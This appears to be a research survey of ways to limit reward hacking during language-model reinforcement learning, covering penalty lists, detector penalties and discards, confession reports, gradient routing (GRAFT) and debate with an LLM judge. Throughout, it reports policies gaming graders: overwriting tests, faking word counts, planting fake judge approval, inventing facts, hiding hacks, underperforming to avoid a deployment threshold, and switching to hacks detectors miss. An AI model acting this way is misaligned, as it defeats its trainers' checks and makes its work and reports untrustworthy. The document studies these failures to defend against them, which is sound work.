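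The sampling limits how early Dynalize can detect a habit. If 1% of answers have the habit, regardless of the prompt, there is about a 4% chance that it will appear in answers to at least two prompts in a round. At 5% of answers the chance is 47%, and at 20% it is 99%. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a habit from appearing, only from spreading further.

### How long training stayed useful

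The researchers trained policies for 200 steps on two tasks. For counselling, the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the outside test was MindEval, in which a judge rates the policy's conversation with a simulated patient from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories, and the outside test was EQ-Bench, which scores stories out of 100.

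| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, with penalties | Writing, reward model alone | Writing, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best test score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average test score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Test score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the test scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. By step 200, the policy's counselling score had fallen 0.32 points from its peak and its writing score had fallen 4.1. With penalties, the scores rose for longer and then fell by 0.12 and 1.6 points. This decline was slower, but the runs ended too soon to show how far it would go. The Dynalize policy at step 200 was still better than the ordinary run's policy at its peak.

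GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient and judged the conversations, so its scores could have been biased towards its own style. Two other judges rated the same conversations and gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead (0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, against 0.45 from GLM 5.2). All three judges are language models, though, and no psychologist or patient rated the results. The lead is largest, at 1.14 points, on whether replies sound natural and free of templates, the quality closest to what the penalties target. On the other four qualities it averages 0.29, and only 0.10 against the best checkpoint of the ordinary run. Each comparison uses one run per method, so a lead of 0.10 could easily be chance.

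### Habits that spread without penalties

In the ordinary counselling run, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew similarly until a penalty covered that opening, and then fell. In the ordinary writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning changed too, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that contained the name of the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59% by the end.

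Each of these habits does little harm in a single answer. A counsellor might say "Okay", but not at the start of most replies. Over 90% of the ordinary policy's counselling replies triggered at least one of the 20 penalties Dynalize had found, and the average was more than four per reply. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. When one client said that irritation "kinda took over", the ordinary policy recapped the client's week, listed three exercises and asked two questions. The policy trained with penalties asked what it had looked like when the irritation took over.

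The most common habits persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed active and the list grew. Some penalties also overlap, despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 are for explanations the client did not ask for, such as how a breathing exercise affects the nervous system. With all five active, a reply could lose 2.5 points for what is arguably one fault. Such explanations are sometimes useful, and the method relies only on GLM 5.2's judgement to avoid penalizing good habits.

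### Retraining the reward model, or fixing the list

A trainer who has a list of exploited habits might prefer to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. For prompts that the policy had answered several times, they paired a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalty with one that triggered a penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 training samples and trained a new reward model.

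The new model was barely more accurate on ordinary test data (78.6% against 78.5%), and policies exploited it in the same way, with MindEval scores rising and then falling while the reward kept climbing. With the new reward model, Dynalize found 15 penalties, most of them different from the earlier ones. One was for closing a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night.", which may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties were for padding. Others, such as the penalty for asking several questions at once, were almost the same as before. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone.

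Giving the reward model more of the conversation did not help either. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect when the policy repeated itself. The test score still fell late in training unless Dynalize was running.

Baldo and colleagues did not test a fixed list of penalties, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from updating the list. The timing suggests that updating matters, because GLM 5.2 had written only six of the 20 counselling penalties and six of the 15 creative writing penalties by step 50. A list frozen then would have missed the rest, including one for offering the client a menu of options. Lyu and colleagues' policies took 10 or 20 steps to switch exploits, and Dynalize looks for new habits two to four times in that span. A fixed list would stay the same until someone noticed the new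 exploit.

### When a penalty is large enough

Judges miss things, so a penalty has to be large enough to deter a hack that sometimes goes unnoticed. Suppose a hack earns 1 point, the detector catches it with probability p, and the fine is c. The hack then pays on average

1 − pc.

With a detection probability p of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, a hack receives an average reward of 0.1. An honest attempt that fails receives 0, so on a problem the policy can't solve, hacking is still the better choice. Raising the penalty to 1.5 lowers the hack's average reward to −0.35. But if p later falls to 0.6, the average returns to 0.1 and hacking is again better than failing honestly. This can happen because policies trained against a detector sometimes become harder to detect.

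Honest attempts matter too. If they succeed with probability s and the detector wrongly flags a share f of them, they pay s − fc on average. Honest work then pays more than the hack only if the fine exceeds

(1 − s) / (p − f).

The table gives this minimum fine when the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts.

| Share of hacks caught | Policy never solves the problem | Solves it 20% of the time | Solves it 50% of the time |
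|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 1.45 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 4.00 | 3.20 | 2.00 |

A penalty equal to the reward is therefore enough to deter reward hacking on problems the policy often solves, but not on the hardest ones, even with a good detector. Raising the penalty also punishes honest attempts more when the detector wrongly flags them.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) tested penalties of different weights on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote programs. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times a detector's score between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.5, a hack that passes the tests still earns 0.5 when the detector scores it at 1. After 120 training steps at that weight, the trained models cheated in 81% of attempts with the paper's own detector and 53% with a rival detector based on self-reports. At a weight of 1, they cheated in 30% to 39%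 of attempts with either detector.

The two detectors' results diverged with longer training. Between steps 260 and 360, at a penalty weight of 1, cheating fell to 0.0% with the paper's detector but stood at 50.9% with the rival detector. Honest solutions made up 21.3% and 12.5% of attempts, respectively. Under the formula, a penalty of 1 can never reduce a hack's reward below that of an unflagged honest failure, but it can reduce it below that of an honest success, which may have become enough to discourage hacking as the policy solved more problems. At a weight of 0.5, the paper's detector still performed worse than the rival, so the ranking of two detectors can depend on the size of the penalty.

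### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

Instead of penalizing a flagged answer, a trainer can discard it, so that it has no effect on the update. (A later section covers methods that keep flagged answers but isolate the updates they cause.) An honest answer flagged by mistake is then lost rather than penalized, but discarding doesn't deter hacking. The policy learns nothing from the hacks that the detector catches and still earns full reward for the ones it misses. By Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure, discarding 90% of hacks leaves a tenth of the original amount, which would delay a takeover by hacks but not prevent it.

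*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two approaches on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could replace the function that tested its code with one that always passed. It earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled. The first round of experiments, in December 2025, used three seeds per setting, which mainly changed the order of the problems. Before training, the policy used or attempted the hack in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps without a detector, it hacked in about 79%.

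The first round compared four detectors. One used the true labels, so it was perfect. Another used the same labels with some flipped at random. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and the fourth was a language model acting as a judge.

| Detector | Flagged answers penalised | Flagged answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
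| Perfect, with 10% of labels flipped | 15% on average; one run of three taken over | more hacking than with a penalty |
| Probe | 0% hacking | one run of three taken over |
| Judge | no run taken over | two runs of three taken over |

Most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or ended with hacks in 40 to 60% of answers, so an average of 15% does not describe a typical run.

Penalties prevented hacking better than discards but left the policy less able to solve problems. With equally accurate detectors, policies trained with discards solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. The judge harmed learning the most. It caught 85 to 95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was only about 50%, so it also flagged many honest solutions. With the perfect detector, both methods produced policies that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised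 the researchers.

The run that failed under a penalty follows the arithmetic above. The fine was 3 points and the detector was right 90% of the time, so a hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, against 0.5 for an honest failure. A fine of 4 would have lowered the hack's average to −0.1. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, and they averaged about 1.25 points after fines for false alarms. Hacking was therefore the worse choice overall, but the better one on problems the policy could not solve.

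### Which choices mattered with ten seeds

In the follow-up study of November 2026, which used ten seeds per setting and 400 steps, discarding every hack with a perfect detector now failed in four of ten runs. The labels may explain why. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and was also wrong, so answers that replaced the tests but contained a correct solution stayed in training and earned full reward. The policy kept learning to replace the tests because these answers were rewarded and no training signal discouraged it.

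Penalties from a standard probe or judge also failed in most runs. The standard probe was trained on other kinds of deception, while the probe in the first round was trained on examples of the loophole itself. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the hack, it again suppressed hacking. A developer would need to have already seen the hack to build such a probe.

Accuracy measured before training poorly predicted whether a detector would hold up. Detectors that made random errors on 10% or 30% of answers did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn. In the three runs where the researchers compared the main judge with other judges, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same answers, so a held-out judge would have been only slightly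 better at detecting the reward hacking.

Several choices made a difference:

- **Catching more hacks.** Detectors with a strict threshold, which flagged few answers, did not stop hacking at all. Lowering the threshold helped, even though it flagged more honest answers.
- **The size of the fine.** Fines of half the reward for a correct solution failed as well. Fines of twice that reward suppressed more hacking, but when they also rose in proportion to the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that solved nothing.
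- **A stronger judge.** GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate before training (85.2% and 85.7%). Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the detector ended up solving 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.
- **Easier problems.** Without any detector, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, but only six of ten did on an easier set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easier runs hardly changed the result, so easier problems did more than delay it.
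- **Discarding when the detector is a probe.** Discards preserved the probe's accuracy better than fines did, although some runs still ended in hacking. Judges gained nothing from the switch.

Most of these choices change a term in the formula for the minimum fine. A lower threshold raises p, easier problems raise s, and a stronger judge keeps p from falling as far. Easier problems also lower the advantage GRPO gives a hack, as they did for Lyu and colleagues.

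The researchers then applied these choices to two other tasks. In one, a medical chat, the policy earned half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe and judge each reduced this agreement by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the half point. With a very low threshold, the probe caught 75% of the bad answers in validation data, up from 18%, but also flagged 48% of the good ones. Although so many good answers were discarded, the policy's agreement with physicians fell by only 1.2 points.

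The other task was writing short biographies, and doubling the weight on detail led the policy to invent facts. The improved judge cut the share of answers with invented facts by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the judge, only 32% of the policy's claims were correct, compared with 23% before training and 11% after training without a detector. A policy trained with the normal weight on detail did better, at 49%.

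All of these experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers understood and could label. A trainer who was unaware of a hack could not calculate the minimum penalty, because they would not know p or s.

### Refreshing the reward with expert feedback

Dynalize and the detectors do not change the main reward. A trainer can also keep updating that reward with new human judgements as the policy's answers change. People can review only a small share of the answers, so whether this method is practical depends on how much feedback it needs. A later section covers graders that learn by training against the policy.

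*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this with a strong language model in place of the human expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, another copy of Qwen3-8B graded them, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and graded plans for AI safety experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The policy trained on the weak grader's scores. At intervals, the expert wrote detailed reviews of the policy's latest answers, the grader learned from these reviews, and training resumed.

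As an upper limit, the researchers trained policies directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 reviews. This raised the expert's rating of the stories by 39 points out of 100 and of the plans by 18. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered. These are the results for stories:

| How the grader used the expert's reviews | Reviews | Share of the gain |
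|---|---|---|
| Not at all | only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| As a rubric in its prompt | about 3,000 in total | up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning, middle version | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning, largest version | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

The smallest version used up to 20 times fewer reviews than direct training, and the largest used about three times fewer. For the experiment plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gain with a tenth of the reviews. Rubrics recovered about 35%, no better than the 39% that the weak grader achieved with no feedback.

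Rubrics helped with stories only at the first update. By later updates, the policy had already moved towards answers that the grader overrated, and a new prompt did little to change the grader's ratings. Fine-tuned graders worked better, provided they learned from the expert's written comments. A grader trained only on the scores, with as many reviews as the largest version, failed within 200 steps of every update. The smallest version, trained only on the comments, still recovered about 80% of the gain.

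Recent feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original policy with graders from different stages of the process. Graders that had seen reviews of later answers recovered the whole gain, but the first grader, which had seen only the untrained policy's answers, did not. This may partly explain why the retrained reward model in the counselling experiment failed. Baldo and colleagues updated it once, using penalties written by a language model, and then left it unchanged while the policy trained.

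When policies trained on the expert's scores for too long, their answers became repetitive, so the researchers had to choose by hand where to stop. They ran each method only once or twice. A human expert would be much slower than Claude. At 15 minutes per story, the 3,000 reviews that the smallest version needs before training begins would take 750 hours.

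## A second reward kept separate from the task reward

Penalties, gates and weighted sums make the second signal part of the answer's reward, so a policy can raise its reward by exploiting errors in that signal. A trainer can avoid this by using the second signal for something other than scoring the answer. OpenAI has used a second reward to score a report that the model writes after its answer. A method called GRAFT uses a detector to select which of the model's parameters to update on an answer, without changing the reward.

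### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking, then the company's frontier reasoning model. After the model answers a request, a system message prompts it to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

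The task reward scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, style and safety. A separate reward model scores only the report, for how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. This second reward trains only the report's tokens, so nothing in the report can raise or lower the reward for the answer. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, confession training made up 25% of cases and used different examples from the task training. In those cases the model still did the task but was rewarded only for its report.

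Keeping the rewards separate can make admitting a hack the better choice for the policy. Suppose a hack has earned the full task reward of 1, and the policy's report earns another 1 if its judge accepts it. The judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials. With separate rewards, admitting the hack earns an average total of 1.9 and denying it earns 1.5. If an admission cancelled the task reward, admitting the hack would earn only 0.9, and the policy would do better to deny it.

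Only the rewards are separate, though. Both of them adjust the same network, so training on reports could still change how the model answers.

### How often the reports missed a fault

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to induce misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. The denominator includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so this figure makes the reports look more reliable than they are. A model that misbehaved in 8% of cases and admitted it in half of those would have a rate of 4%.

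A summary of the research, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, gives more detail. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. Across the five that tested for invented facts, the results were:

| | Reported a fault | Reported no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a fact | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not invent a fact | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore failed to confess about 7% of its inventions and falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had invented nothing. These rates are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%. False confessions don't lower the policy's task reward, but a developer who reads the reports has to sort through them.

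### Accurate reports while the task judge was failing

In the experiment most relevant to reward hacking, OpenAI used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the reports. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. The judge accepted many of these labels as correct. Its scores for the answers went up while a stronger evaluator's went down.

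The reports improved over the same period. By the end, the policy reported nearly every failure to meet the word counts, although the judge of its reports was just as easy to fool. In one example, the policy labelled a chef's letter with false word counts, then wrote in its report that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

This is the clearest case so far of one reward staying useful while a policy exploited another. However, it covers only one exploit, and the fault is easy to state and check. OpenAI did not repeat the run without the confession reward, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from it. A policy that has learned a trick might also get better at recognising it without extra training.

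### When admitting a fault is easier than hiding it

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the result with a programming example. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the policy learns to hack. In its report, the policy could try to fool the judge too, again with a 50% chance of success, or it could show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, an honest report earns more reward on average.

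The judge can therefore be unreliable, as long as

chance of accepting a true admission > chance of accepting a false denial.

A blatant hack easily meets this condition because the policy has the evidence, and the judge only has to check one specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

Denying a subtle hack may earn more reward than confessing it. Suppose the judge detects some tampering only 2% of the time, so it accepts 98% of denials. If the honest explanation is complicated and the judge misjudges it 10% of the time, denial earns more. The policy could also avoid an outright lie by listing a few minor faults and leaving out the serious one. A reward for completeness prevents this only if the judge can tell that something is missing. Confessions should therefore work best on the hacks that are easiest for a good judge to confirm.

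A model also can't report faults it doesn't detect. In OpenAI's error analysis, almost all unreported faults came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected.

### Later tests of honest reporting

Barak and colleagues compared a model's reports from before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the reports from after training more often stated that it had broken an instruction, while the earlier ones had expressed uncertainty. This change could reflect greater thoroughness more than greater honesty, since the researchers found no deliberate omissions even before the training.

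Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

Training seems to matter for whether a model's report adds anything to its answer. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model filled in a structured record of its own work because the prompt asked for one, but it wrote the record in the same output as the answer, and the record mirrored the answer's prose.

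*Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, gives reason for caution about how far trained honesty transfers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short dialogues in which it admits that an answer was wrong, using either its own mistakes or wrong answers it never gives. They then used a system prompt to tell the model to argue for a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, and measured how much more often it admitted an error when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points after training on answers it never gives, but only 5 after training on its own mistakes, no better than the original model.

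OpenAI's confessions also concern the model's own answers, so their honesty might weaken under similar pressure. The comparison is loose, because Chaurasia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on one model, mostly with a single seed. Their more honest model was also impractical, because it got 48% of the factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly wrong, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes.

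Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, separated the weights as well. They trained the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is off while the model answers and on during the review, so training the reporter cannot change the answers. They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of a reward model, such as one for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so.

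| Reviewer | Affected answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with its adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had no training as a reviewer, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% doesn't come only from inside knowledge. But some reviews named the invented preference behind an answer, which is hard to explain without such knowledge. In the best version, the adapter was also on while the model reread its answer. Keeping it off then, so that the review used the model's original internal states, lowered overall accuracy from 96% to between 85% and 87%.

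Dietz and colleagues trained the reporter on reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, not with a second reinforcement learning reward. They showed that a model can reveal a hack it has learned to hide, but they did not test whether the reporter would withstand training against a fallible judge.

### Confining what the policy learns from a hack

Confessions don't remove the hacking from the model. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, try to remove it with GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). Like a penalty, GRAFT needs a detector, but it doesn't change any answer's reward.

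The trainer first freezes the starting model and adds two small adapters to every layer. One, the retain adapter, is for wanted behaviour, and the other, the forget adapter, is for hacks. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the main experiment, the two together add about 0.7% to the model's size. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes its answers with both adapters on, and each answer gets its usual reward.
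2. The detector checks the answers. An unflagged answer updates both adapters.
3. A flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
4. The policy also practises a related task with only the retain adapter on, so that it learns to work without the other one. Ideally, this task offers no way to hack.

After training, the trainer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling in the third step keeps the overall push towards flagged hacks as strong as in ordinary training. Without it, flagged hacks would spread more slowly than unflagged ones, and the detector would act as a mild penalty.

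GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages, because flagged hacks raise the group's average reward and so lower the advantages of honest answers. Suppose that in a group of eight, four flagged hacks and one honest solution earn 1, and three honest failures earn 0. The group's mean is 0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.48, so the honest solution would normally get an advantage of 0.77. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean of the unflagged answers, 0.25, which gives the honest solution an advantage of 1.55. The retain adapter then learns by comparing honest answers with each other.

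### The hacks that the detector missed

The main task is a number game called Countdown. Given 44, 19 and 35, for example, the policy has to reach 98 using each number once. It returns a solution and a test in separate files, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test. The policy can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The detector catches every replaced test and nothing else.

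| Training | Answers that hack |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, detector unused | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without the related practice task | 0.4% |

Under a penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test and removed the number check instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer with the same detector would have seen a high reward and no flags, and might have concluded that the policy was honest.

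GRAFT's policy replaced the test in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter eliminated nearly all of these replacements. On a version of the game with no way to cheat, the remaining model solved 79.2% of problems, compared with 60.2% for the starting model. That is a gain of 19 points, although the paper's text reports about 16.

The undetected hacks never spread during training, so GRAFT had few of them to remove. Ward and colleagues suggest that a policy which already earns the full reward by replacing the test gains nothing by switching to another hack. A penalty takes that reward away, so the policy can then gain by finding an undetected hack. Discarding flagged answers has the same effect. If this explanation is right, GRAFT's protection on this task depends on the detector catching the hack that the policy would have settled on anyway.

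Smaller experiments tested GRAFT in settings where undetected hacks did appear. A 135-million-parameter model was trained on six toy tasks. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned an extra 0.1 reward for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The detector missed only "indeed". When detected hacks were penalised, the model used "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, penalising or discarding detected hacks left high rates of undetected hacking, while deleting GRAFT's forget adapter removed both detected and undetected hacks.

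The researchers are less sure why this worked. The forget adapter may learn a general tendency to hack from the flagged answers, so that the retain adapter learns less from unflagged hacks. Tests on other programming tasks give this explanation some support. With both adapters on, the Countdown policy wrote the expected answers directly into its code on LeetCode-Hackable, which it could not have practised in Countdown. It hacked in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after the forget adapter was removed. But in four of five further variations of the prompt, its hacking rate stayed close to the starting model's even with both adapters on.

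### Where GRAFT falls short

The result can depend on which hacks the detector catches. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detected and undetected words in a toy addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. The toy tasks also didn't avoid penalties entirely. For the practice step, the researchers used the same task and penalised flagged answers, which applied to 128 of the 640 answers in each step.

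GRAFT cannot help if the policy stops producing honest answers, because the retain adapter has nothing useful to learn from. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where penalties worked slightly better. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. In the toy tasks, policies trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with penalties, even when the detector caught only a tenth of the detectable hacks, but they often performed worse on the task itself.

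Ward and colleagues used simple rules as detectors and chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. A language model used as a detector makes less predictable errors, and they did not test one in reinforcement learning. They also did not train any model larger than 8 billion parameters this way. In a version of Countdown where only half of the problems allowed cheating, a simpler method did as well as GRAFT. The simpler method tells the policy to cheat during training and removes that instruction afterwards.

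They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, but trained it with supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and a random 20% of those hacks were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, almost every method had a hack rate below about 5%, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary use. Random gaps in the labels are also easier to handle than a detector that always misses the same kind of hack.

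### Keeping the information or removing the habit

A model trained to confess may hack as often as before, but confessions give the developer something different from what GRAFT gives, which is a record of many of the hacks, possibly including kinds that no detector covers. If the developer starts to penalise the hacks that the model reports, the model again has an incentive to hide them, and the ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could then lose their value.

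GRAFT aims for a final model that rarely hacks, but if an undetected hack reaches the retain adapter, the developer sees no sign of it, just as after a penalty. Confessions could help find such cases. A trainer might even use them as GRAFT's detector, since a flag in GRAFT doesn't reduce the answer's reward. Ward and colleagues did not test this, and the combination would still miss the subtle hacks that confessions miss.

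Some of these ideas had already appeared in *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a 2025 forum post. It suggests asking a model whether it hacked, and using gradient routing to isolate hacking in parameters that can be turned off. It also proposes training the model to correct a flagged action without training it on the original action. If a detector flags 5% of a model's actions, the model learns to retry those actions properly, and the detector should keep flagging about 5% of first attempts. A sudden fall would be a warning sign that the training had affected the first attempts too.

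A commenter on the post suggests having the model write two answers to each prompt. In the first, the model tries to maximise the automatic reward, and only that reward is used to score it. In the second, the model gives the answer the developers would want, and careful human feedback is used to score some of these answers. The model could then exploit the automatic reward in the first answer without learning that users want the same behaviour in the second.

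This proposal appears to be untested. It would work only if skills carried over from the first answer to the second and hacks did not, even though both answers would come from the same weights. The human feedback would also have to be good enough to catch any hacks that did carry over. The commenter thought the method was probably too complicated to be practical unless it worked extremely well, and put the chance of that below 20%.

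## A critic trained to find faults: debate before an LLM judge

In debate, an opponent earns a reward for pointing out a model's faults, whereas a model that writes confessions earns one for reporting its own. Irving and others proposed debate as a training method in 2018. As *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) explains, the idea is that a person who can't judge an answer directly may still be able to judge an argument about it, if the debaters narrow their disagreement to smaller claims. In recent experiments, the judge is usually a language model weaker than the debaters.

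### How each side earns its reward

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model plays two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution. As the critic, it reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then reads all of this and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If a share r of the votes goes to the solver, the rewards are

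solver: r, critic: 1 − r.

Both roles reason privately before they write, and the judge sees only the visible text. A critique that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The solver counts 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, subtracts the 4 multiples of 24 as the overlap, and answers 37. Without a critic, the judge might accept this in six of eight votes, and the solver would earn 0.75. But the critic points out that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 and isn't a multiple of 24, so the solution counts it twice. The overlap is the eight multiples of 12, which makes the answer 33. The solver now gets only one of the eight votes, so it earns 0.125 and the critic earns 0.875.

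If a correct solution earns 0.875 with or without the critique, the critique widens the gap between the rewards for the correct and wrong solutions from 0.125 to 0.75. Training then pushes the solver much more strongly toward the correct method.

But the critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, and a false objection can do that too. If the critic invents an error in a correct solution and wins six votes, it earns 0.75 and the solver earns 0.25.

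Each training example trains either the critic or the solver. To train the critic, the system samples several critiques of one solution. To train the solver, it samples several solutions and one critique of each. About half of every batch trains the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Splitting the batch and lowering the learning rate both make debate slower than training with the judge alone.

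After training, the developers keep only the solver's first answer, so users never see the critique. The critique exists to make the training reward more accurate, so it doesn't have to be fair or even true. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They want the solver's first answer to withstand that kind of criticism.

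Debate works only if both roles try to win, because two misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers assume that the model isn't misaligned enough to do this when training starts, and that competing for reward will keep it from learning to.

### A higher peak that lasted

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

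With the judge alone, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training on the known answers.

Accuracy under debate reached a higher peak and, more importantly, stayed there, so stopping the run at the right time matters less. It levelled off about 40% of the way through, but Kenton and colleagues report time only as a share of each run, so it is unclear how many steps the plateau lasted.

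Three runs used the judge alone, four used debate and one used the known answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

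TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing one has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 72%, because a judge that accepts nearly everything is usually right when most solutions are correct. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

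Without a critic, the policy began to write remarks in its solutions as if they came from the judge or an opponent, and the judge accepted these solutions. Such remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in order on a pile, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the policy had to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. It assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the others have been typed. The policy filled the rest of its solution with imagined approval, including the words "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

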